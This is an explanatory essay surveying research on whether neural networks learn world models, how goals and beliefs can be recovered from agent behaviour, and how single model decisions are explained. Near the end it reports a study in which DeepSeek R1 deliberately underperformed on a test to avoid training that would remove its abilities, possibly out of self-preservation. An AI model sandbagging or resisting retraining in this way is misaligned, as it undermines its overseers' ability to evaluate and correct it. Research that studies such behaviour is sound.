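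Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that its predictions don't follow Newton's law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If its predictions were just inaccurate, no short formula would fit them well, and the search for a formula could settle on a different bad one each time. The reference method shows only that the search works on good predictions. Adding random errors to true forces and running the search five times would show whether noise alone produces five different formulas.

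A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so its positions hardly reveal that mass, $m_1$. But this missing information can't explain the network's failure on our own solar system, because Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motions do reveal their relative masses, and it still did badly even though they gave it two known values from each test orbit.

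### Ellipses or forces?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more related than any other two tokens, so the network has to learn from examples which bins are next to each other. Liu and colleagues conclude that this encoding kept the original network from learning a proper map of space.

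Liu and colleagues made three changes. The first was to have the network handle coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions are similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues also found that it could do worse when there was plenty of training data, because small errors build up as the network continues from its own predictions. The predicted planet may then fall into the sun or fly off into space.

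The second change dealt with this by adding small random errors to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for them. When the amount of error was well chosen, the network predicted orbits more accurately than the best token-based networks at every amount of training data tested.

The third change limited how many earlier positions the network could use. Liu and colleagues then trained linear probes on the network's internal activity to read the force on the planet and the measurements that define its elliptical orbit.

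| Earlier positions available | Force, $R^2$ | Ellipse, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. Two positions show too little of the curve for that, but they do show how fast the planet is moving and in what direction. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is then roughly

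$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\vec a_t$ is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet in a straight line at constant speed. The only other thing the network needs is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. So the short context comes close to forcing the network to calculate the force, and it is not surprising that a probe can find it there. Nor was the force the best route to accurate predictions. The networks with longer contexts made smaller errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less affected by noise in any one of them.

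This reply overturns the idea that an ordinary transformer can't learn to represent Newtonian forces. It also weakens the inference that a network that fails the Newtonian test must be using a collection of rules of thumb, because it could be using a single coherent description of orbits. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, compares this to the way people predict the path of a ball by extending its curve, without solving equations. He suggests training on more varied motion to get a network to learn Newton's laws, since ellipses don't help predict chaotic systems.

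But the reply doesn't show that Vafa and colleagues' network was using ellipses. Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in networks with a different encoding and different training, and Liu admits to skipping over the encoding in the post that says the original transformer was learning Kepler's laws. Liu and colleagues' results also agree with the original finding in one respect, since without the limit on context, training a transformer to predict orbits did not lead it to a mainly Newtonian description.

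The possibility of a Keplerian network also reveals a weakness in the orbit version of the probe. If the sun's mass is known, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa, so Kepler's and Newton's descriptions pick out the same states. R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two states are the same, so they would treat the two descriptions as equivalent. The orbit version doesn't, because it fine-tunes the network on simple functions of Newton's quantities, which may be complicated functions of Kepler's. A Keplerian network could therefore do badly even if it had all the information about the state.

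Running the probe again with simple functions of the ellipse would help show which description the network uses. If the original network did well on those functions and badly on Newton's, that would support Liu's interpretation. If it did badly on both, rules of thumb would become a more likely explanation, though the network might also be using some third description.

### A test of learning, not of a fixed network

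Vafa and colleagues say that they are testing a learning algorithm. They define a *foundation model* as something that takes a dataset and returns a way of making predictions, whether through fine-tuning or from examples in a prompt. They tried prompting with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' guesses for the force at the other points were poor.

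A probe score depends on the fine-tuning as well as the network. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer on 10 examples, its R-IB was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363, so it mostly gave the same answer to every input. With 500 examples, its R-IB was 0.578 and its D-IB was 0.853. The transformer had the highest R-IB of the five networks with 10 examples, but both Mamba networks scored higher with 500. The number of training steps strongly affected the RNN's scores but barely changed the transformer's after the first 50 steps.

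Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning a network can destroy the knowledge that the test is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared two ways of extracting the force from the network. In one, they trained a linear probe on the network's internal activity without changing its weights. In the other, they fine-tuned the whole network.

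| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

These figures are averages over 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training. The same kind of probe did far worse on the raw positions, so the unchanged network had evidently done much of the force calculation already. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read from the neurons that had changed most.

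One cause may be the fine-tuning data. In Internò and colleagues' recreation of the original dataset, every star had the same mass, while the network's first training had covered a wide range of masses. Fine-tuning on such narrow data does little to preserve what the network needs for other stars, so the collapse to 0.05 may be due as much to this dataset as to fine-tuning in general. The collapse was also very uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

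The 0.91 is good evidence that the network contained information about the force before fine-tuning, though it is slightly inflated because Internò and colleagues chose which layer to read from using the same test orbits. It doesn't show that the network used the force to predict orbits. A network that fitted ellipses could also contain enough information for a linear probe to estimate the force fairly well, as the networks with long contexts did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

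Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. Internò and colleagues tested several networks on a simulated supernova, which none of them predicted well. Linear probes on the unchanged networks could barely recover the energy of the gas, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network to predict the energy.

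A good check for this second problem is to fine-tune an untrained copy in the same way. If it does equally well, the success came from the fine-tuning. This check helps less with the first problem, because a trained network that has lost its knowledge may score as low as an untrained one that never had any. To test for the first problem, researchers can vary the amount of fine-tuning and use more diverse examples. If the score recovers, the original fine-tuning method was at fault.

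Vafa and colleagues could reply that people adapt foundation models to new tasks by fine-tuning them, so knowledge that disappears during fine-tuning is of little practical use. That reasonably defends the probe as a test of usefulness, since a scientist who wants to predict forces from a hundred labelled examples should care about the poor result. But the poor result is much weaker evidence about how the original network predicted orbits, because fine-tuning changed the network.

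In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) separately measure how accurately a network continues an orbit from its own predictions and how well it learns to predict force from 25 labelled points per orbit. In one experiment, they trained a network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as to predict positions. The network's position forecasts improved, even though the part that output angular momentum was not used to generate them. But across their experiments, more accurate readings of a physical quantity did not reliably lead to better long forecasts.

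## Giving an agent different goals to recover what it knows or wants

Some agents, such as the robot models in LIBERO, take their goal as an input, so a researcher can give them one goal after another without fine-tuning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent is competent at enough goals that take several steps, a researcher can calculate from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each outcome in its environment.

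### The setting

The proof covers environments with a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a state $s'$ with *transition probability* $P_{ss'}(a)$, or $P$ for short. These probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of all the transition probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

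The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues join these into sequences that the agent must complete in order, then join sequences into either-or goals, which the agent achieves by completing any one of the sequences. The *goal depth* $n$ is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence.

For an agent with *failure rate* $\delta$, the chance of achieving each goal up to depth $n$ must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible policy's chance. If the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The proof also assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

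### One either-or goal

Suppose a robot stands in a hall, facing a door that sticks. Each push opens the door with a probability of 0.3, which the tester doesn't know. The robot can always return to the hall, where the door will have shut again. The tester gives the robot the goal of either turning left now and then opening the door at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or turning right now and then opening it more than $k$ times in ten pushes.

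The robot can't change how often the door opens. It can only pick the more likely half of the goal, and its first turn shows which half it picked. The tester records the turn and repeats the test with a different $k$.

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left |
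| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left |

The best robot switches from right to left at $k = 3$, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives 0.3. The exact match is partly luck, because the robot would also switch at $k = 3$ if the door opened 33% of the time. More pushes give a finer estimate.

A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ must also switch at 3, because turning left at $k = 2$ would give it only 62% of the best possible chance, and it has to reach 90%. With $\delta = 0.5$ it could turn left at $k = 2$ or right at $k = 3$, so the switch might come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

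Each push adds two simple goals to the sequence, one for pushing the door and one for getting the required result. The first turn adds one more, so $m$ pushes make a goal of depth $2m + 1$, or 21 for ten pushes. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

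$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51, which allows 25 tries, and about 0.053 at depth 201, which allows 100 tries. Halving the error takes four times as many tries, as in an opinion poll.

A poor agent can still reveal an accurate model if it keeps up its modest success rate on deep enough goals. With $\delta = 0.9$, the agent needs only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, and the error bound still falls to 0.053 at depth 1,801.

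Rare events are harder to recover. For $P = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound at depth 201 is 0.0105, which is larger than the probability. An agent could therefore treat such an event as impossible and still meet the standard.

Richens and colleagues proved in a companion theorem that the method fails for agents that pursue only the outcome of their next action. Suppose the tester asks the robot to have the door open one step from now, and it pushes rather than pulls. If it is choosing well, pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but both might work 1% of the time or 99% of the time. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so even perfect choices on every immediate goal are compatible with any value of $P$ from 0 to 1.

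Neither theorem conflicts with what Vafa and colleagues found in Othello. Their networks were given no goals and learned to predict one move at a time, so the main theorem gives no reason to expect them to contain a full model of the board.

### Agents that break the assumptions

A real agent may do very well on some goals and fail completely on others, which makes the worst-case $\delta$ equal to 1 and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. At every goal depth they tried, each agent failed completely on some goals, but the recovered models were still often fairly accurate.

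| Training steps | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly helped, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own knowledge. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. An estimate from 100 tries of a probability of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error in the bottom row.

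These agents had an explicit model by design, since they estimated the transition probabilities from their training steps and planned with the estimates. The recovery procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure works on imperfect agents. The experiment gives no evidence that agents built without a model end up with one, a claim that only the theorem supports.

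### What it means for a policy to contain a model

The theorem shows that an agent's responses to all the goals determine the transition probabilities to within the stated error, so any agent that has acquired those responses must also have acquired that information. Richens and colleagues accept that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

Suppose the robot's program is a lookup table with the entries "$k = 2$: turn right", "$k = 3$: turn left", and so on for every goal. A tester could recover 0.3 from this robot as easily as from one that calculates the odds, even though the number appears nowhere in the program and the robot never predicts anything. A table for every goal would be impossibly large in most environments, so a capable agent probably doesn't work this way, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

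The tester's assumptions determine whether the recovered numbers describe the world or the agent's beliefs. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the door opens 60% of the time. It will switch at $k = 6$, and the tester will recover 0.6. A tester who assumed that the robot was competent would be wrong about the door. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure and bound also work if the tester instead assumes that the agent chooses well according to its own model, in which case 0.6 correctly describes the robot's belief about the door.

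The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, or be unable to work out which half of an either-or goal is more likely. That calculation is an auxiliary demand, like counting in the letter puzzles. Richens and colleagues note that a probe might still find the knowledge in such a case.

Some knowledge doesn't show up in an agent's responses to new goals. If a light and a buzzer always come on in the same step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether one causes the other. It would need that knowledge if someone disconnected the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to a changed goal.

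### Randomness, hidden states and partial competence

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot could toss a coin to decide its first turn. It would go for the likelier half of the goal in half of its attempts, so it would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but we could learn nothing about the door from its turns.

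Cifuentes also simplified the goals. The original either-or goal with 100 tries covers every possible order of successes and failures, about $10^{30}$ sequences. His version offers only two, such as opening the door on one push or failing on $j$ pushes in a row. The door above opens with probability 0.3, and the probability of $j$ failures in a row is 0.343 for $j = 3$ and 0.240 for $j = 4$. The best robot therefore chooses the failures when $j = 3$ and the opening when $j = 4$. Those two choices place $P$ between 0.276 and 0.318.

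His last extension is to environments where the agent can't see which state it is in. Even if every state looks the same, the agent needs $P$ to choose the right first turn. That is the only choice it has to get right, because the goals have no time limit and it can then wander at random until it has made all the required tries.

This version depends on stating the goals in terms of the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the best agent might not need to know the true probabilities. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of the observations instead. They assume that a tester can reset the environment and repeatedly return the agent to the same history.

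Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the idea of an agent that is competent everywhere. They proved that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on the goal and the current state, it can't keep its failure rate on all goals under any fixed limit below 1 as the goals get deeper. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that handles each stage of a task 99% as well as possible handles 100 stages in a row only 37% as well as possible. We therefore can't count on ever deeper goals to make the recovered model as accurate as we like.

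Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals that let the agent choose between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r + 1$. In ten pushes of the door, three openings are more likely than either two or four only if $P$ lies between 3/11 and 4/11. The table compares the guaranteed errors for $P = 0.5$ and 100 tries.

| Result | Agent | Largest error, $\delta = 0.01$ | Largest error, $\delta = 0.1$ |
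|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Never chooses at random | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Cifuentes | May choose at random | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| Lu and colleagues | Competent on this transition | 0.008 | 0.037 |

The last bound is much tighter when the agent is nearly perfect. But with $\delta = 0.1$ it never drops below 0.031, however many tries the goal includes, while the other two keep falling towards zero.

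The drawback of working piece by piece is that the tester must already know each transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues certify a transition by checking whether the agent's choices fit that probability. Their method can therefore show where an agent's knowledge is reliable, but a tester can't use it to learn about an unfamiliar environment.

Lu and colleagues tried the audit in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. They say they can't tell whether an inaccurate model or bad planning caused those failures, and they proved that there is always a false model of the environment in which a failing agent's choices look good.

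### From behaviour to goals

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning means finding a policy when the environment and the goal are known. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means trying to recover the goal from the environment and the policy. The goal is usually a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

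An agent's behaviour in a single environment is rarely enough to identify its reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square $x$. Every move it makes in that maze can fit either a reward at $x$ alone, or a reward at $x$ plus a smaller one at another square, $y$, which the agent passes through whenever $y$ lies on a shortest path to $x$.

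Moving the walls of a maze helps show what an agent wants. In one new maze, the agent's behaviour shows that location $y$ is rewarding. In another, location $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, and the agent goes to $y$. If the distances are exactly 11 and 4, the discount factor is 0.8, and the agent stays wherever it arrives, then the reward at $y$ must be at least $0.8^{7}$, or about 21%, of the reward at $x$. Langosco and colleagues used the same logic when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

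Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what the best agent does. A reward that is equal everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh set both cases aside and show that well-chosen environments can remove the rest of the ambiguity.

Their method for a tester who can redesign the environment at will resembles the either-or goals. After finding the best and worst states, the tester offers the agent a choice between staying in some state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which the agent switches show how much that state is worth to it. The tester can do this for all the states at once, halving the uncertainty each time, so about 20 experiments are enough to find the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the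 full range.

Testers usually have less freedom than that. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10 and five squares a reward of 1. They tried many combinations of maze and settings, and with a single maze, every combination got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the reward also remains ambiguous when a person works alongside the agent to help it learn the reward, if they share only one environment.

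### Liking the action or liking what follows

The source of the ambiguity is easiest to see in agents that choose partly at random, because the frequency of each choice then shows how strongly the agent favours it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that usually take better actions but sometimes take worse ones, with a known number $\lambda$ setting the amount of randomness. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that such an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, then every reward function that explains its policy has the form

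$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\,v(s').$$

Here $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, counting everything that follows, and it can be any function. So even a complete record of the policy leaves one number per state undetermined. We can recover the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads, but not how much each contributes.

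Suppose an agent with $\lambda = 1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$ picks action A 2.7 times as often as action B. It could be getting an immediate reward of 1 for A and nothing for B. It could also be getting no immediate reward for either action but a reward of 2 one step after A, which is worth 1 after discounting. If the same agent had $\gamma = 0.9$, the ratio would still be 2.7 under the first explanation but would be 6.0 under the second.

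Cao and colleagues proved that an agent's policies under two discount factors, or in two environments where actions have different enough effects, determine its reward up to an added constant. With real data, the environments should differ a good deal, because when they are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policy can become large errors in the reward. Recovering the true reward matters for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere, since a reward that only fits its behaviour in one environment may give wrong predictions in another.

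### When the agent may be irrational

All these methods for recovering rewards assume that the agent pursues its reward well, or errs only in a known way. Without that assumption, observing the agent in new environments can't determine its reward. An agent that heads for $x$ in every maze might want to reach $x$ and plan perfectly, or want to avoid $x$ and plan as badly as possible. Both agents would make the same moves in any maze, because reversing both the reward and the planning cancels out.

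Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised this problem in 2018. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve it, because describing the perverse agent takes only two more minus signs than describing the sensible one. We reject the perverse explanation because we already believe, independently of this agent's behaviour, that agents tend to get what they want.

An agent's preferences are even harder to infer from its behaviour when its beliefs are also unknown. Richens and colleagues note that we could assign a world model and a set of preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random, though it needs neither. The same uncertainty arises when a language-model agent leaves a job unfinished, since it may have lacked the ability, misjudged the situation or been pursuing a different goal.

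Particular faults are easier to test for than irrationality in general. In Amin and Singh's maze, an agent that can plan only ten steps ahead would also go to $y$ when $x$ is 11 steps away, however much it valued $x$. A tester could distinguish this agent from one that discounts later rewards by moving both squares seven steps further away. The discounting agent should still choose $y$, because both rewards shrink by the same factor. The ten-step planner would have no reason to head for either square, because both would be beyond its planning range.

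A similar check works for the robot at the door. If it turns left from $k = 2$ onwards, it may be treating the door as opening only 20% of the time, or it may favour left turns. The tester can swap the turns, so that turning left now stands for the door opening more than $k$ times. A robot with the mistaken belief will still switch at 2, while one that favours left turns will switch later, for example at 4.

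## Explaining a single decision and testing the explanation

Sometimes researchers start from one output that nobody expected and have to work out what caused it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a case involving the language model Gemma-3-27B. A user asked it to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
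  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, usually answering 2 to 9. When Karvonen and colleagues changed only the parameter names, to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

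They found this case with CHIVE, a largely automatic procedure with four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. *Screen.* A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response.
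3. *Investigate.* An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and has another model answer the yes-or-no question for each. It runs about 10 to 15 of these experiments, some of them meant to refute competing explanations.
4. *Verify.* A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues keep those that score at least 8 out of 10.

The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout, so the agent can't redefine the mistake to suit its results.

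Karvonen and colleagues then turn individual experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the results in between. This reduces mislabelling due to chance but doesn't eliminate it. An edit that really lowers a rate from 65% to 35% would still appear to lower it by less than 15 points about one time in nine.

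Only the measured changes serve as labels, because the agent's written explanations can be wrong. In the `randomNum` case, the agent considered whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to seem helpful. Asking Gemma to look for bugs reduced the error rate from 87% to 43%, yet the agent recorded the idea as refuted. The result shows that reluctance isn't the whole cause, but the drop is large enough that reluctance could be part of the cause. The drop could also have come from Gemma checking the function more carefully when asked.

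### Causes that work only together

The agent tried several other pairs of names.

| Parameter names | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` | 87% |
| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |

Renaming the parameters to `upper` and `lower` serves as a rough baseline. It replaces both names, as renaming them to `a` and `b` does, but most of the errors remain. The meaning of the names therefore matters, not just whether they change.

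The table also shows an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one factor depends on whether another is present. Gemma rarely makes the mistake unless both names suggest the limits of a range. When the names are `max` and `min`, replacing either one lowers the error rate by at least 70 points. When both names are neutral, introducing `min` raises the error rate by only 14 points, and introducing `max` doesn't raise it at all. A researcher who ran only one of these sets of tests would conclude either that each name causes almost all the errors by itself or that neither has much effect.

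### An email with several causes behind it

In an Alignment Forum post, Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues (2026) investigated a decision with more causes. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company in Myanmar. The company's documents included a legal review showing that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed these concerns in the email in 65% of runs.

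Singh and colleagues then changed one part of the scenario at a time.

| Change | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Disclosure would cause the company significant damage | 64% |
| The company is in Sweden | 59% |
| A legal assessment calls the operations lawful | 56% |
| The investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| No mention that the workflow is automated and rarely reviewed | 51% |
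| The client watches vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The legal review contains nothing worrying | 0% |

Replacing people with vehicles, which removed the ethical content, had the largest effect of any single factor. Singh and colleagues describe this effect as roughly three times the size of any other, but it is closer to twice the size if we count the sentence about the automated workflow, which they treat as a condition that makes Kimi readier to act on its concerns. Disclosure fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together.

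The country seemed to matter little until other causes were removed. The next table starts from a version without the main ethical and legal triggers. The "misleading description" is a sentence saying that the company's investor materials refer to the client's work only as "regional security services".

| | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading description mentioned | 18% | 13% |
| Misleading description not mentioned | 19% | 3% |

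Changing only the country lowers disclosure by 5 points, and removing only the sentence leaves it about the same. Doing both lowers it by 15 points. Either the original country or the sentence is probably often enough to prompt disclosure, so changing just one has less effect.

This makes it impossible to say how many points the country is "responsible for". Changing the country first accounts for 5 of the 15 points, but changing it after removing the sentence lowers disclosure by 16 points.

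Chance may explain part of the pattern. If we assume that each percentage comes from 100 runs, the fall from 19% to 3% would be strong evidence that the country matters in the stripped-down scenario. But the 95% interval for the change from 65% to 59% in the full scenario would run from a rise of 7 points to a fall of 19, so the country might matter just as much there. The evidence that the country has an effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that other causes hide that effect in the full scenario.

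Testing every combination of six factors would require 64 versions of the scenario. Removing each factor from the full scenario, and restoring each one to a version with all six removed, would require only 14, including the two starting versions. This would detect the effects of both the parameter names and the country, but it could miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other factors are present.

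### Who receives the email

Singh and colleagues also changed the recipient and kept the surveillance the same. Disclosure ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for landlords.

| Recipient | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| Company considering a takeover | 56% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Licensing regulator | 23% |
| Internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

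They conclude that Kimi discloses mainly to protect people who are about to make a financial decision. A general wish to expose the surveillance should have led Kimi to disclose more to reporters and regulators, so the results count against that explanation.

Confidentiality and relevance could produce much the same ranking. The board is entitled to see the legal review, an internal document, but sending it to a reporter would be a leak, and a landlord has little to do with the company's clients. A researcher could separate these explanations by having the landlords decide whether to lend the company money. If Kimi protects people with money at stake, disclosure to them should rise sharply. Emailing investors who have signed a confidentiality agreement would test the confidentiality explanation.

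### Checking that the edit did its job

A disappointing result may mean that the explanation is wrong or that the edit to the scenario didn't change what it was meant to. Singh and colleagues checked the vehicle version by having Kimi write a note justifying its changes to the email. Ethical reasons appeared in 26% of the notes, compared with 84% in the original scenario. The edit therefore removed most, but not all, of the ethical concern, which may still explain some of the remaining 35% disclosure.

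Another of their cases shows how a weak edit can mislead. DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would lead to training that removed its abilities. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, possibly to preserve itself or because it thought the user wanted a low score. When Singh and colleagues added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, it still did badly in 34.9% of runs. This doesn't rule out a misunderstanding, because R1's written reasoning often mentioned the added sentence but gave priority to the original document. With more thorough clarifications, the rate fell to 4.2%.

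Singh and colleagues conclude that confusion about the user's wishes explains nearly all of the behaviour. But their clarifications also made the threat less prominent. One clarification moved the threat into a list of changes to the document and marked it as removed, though the text still made clear that the consequences applied. This could have led R1 to take the threat less seriously, in which case the behaviour would also drop if self-preservation were the cause.

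### Testing an explanation on new cases

An explanation that fits every experiment already run may still fail on the next one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes judging explanations by their *counterfactual simulatability*, meaning whether they help someone predict the model's output on other, related inputs. For example, a model might answer "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explain that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has led the reader to a wrong prediction.

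They measure an explanation's *precision* as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} 1\big(h(x'),\,o(x')\big),$$

where $C$ is the set of new inputs for which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ is the answer a reader infers for input $x'$, and $o(x')$ is the model's real answer. As before, $1(a,b)$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and 0 otherwise. They also measure *generality*, which is higher when the new inputs in $C$ differ more from one another. "All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles have strong wings", because it implies answers about many more animals.

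A sensible explanation can have low precision. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. This implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 then answered that it is not. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, and the explanations that people found most convincing were no more precise than the rest.

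That 80% is hard to interpret, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor guess the model's answer to a new question twice, first after seeing the original question and the model's answer to it, and then after also seeing the explanation. The improvement between the two guesses measures how much the explanation adds. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two-stage design with both people and language models as predictors.

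Passing this test supports a decision rule but gives little evidence about the mechanism behind it. For example, the rule "Gemma makes the mistake when both names suggest limits" predicts whether Gemma will make the mistake with new names, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at the wrong range.

### Three tools that did not improve predictions

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's claims to test whether reading a model's internal activity helps to predict its behaviour. A predictor model read a transcript and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools:

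- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes the activity at a chosen word in ordinary sentences.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activity down into a small number of labelled features.

The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

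| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions, and two made them clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, and more tool calls made no difference.

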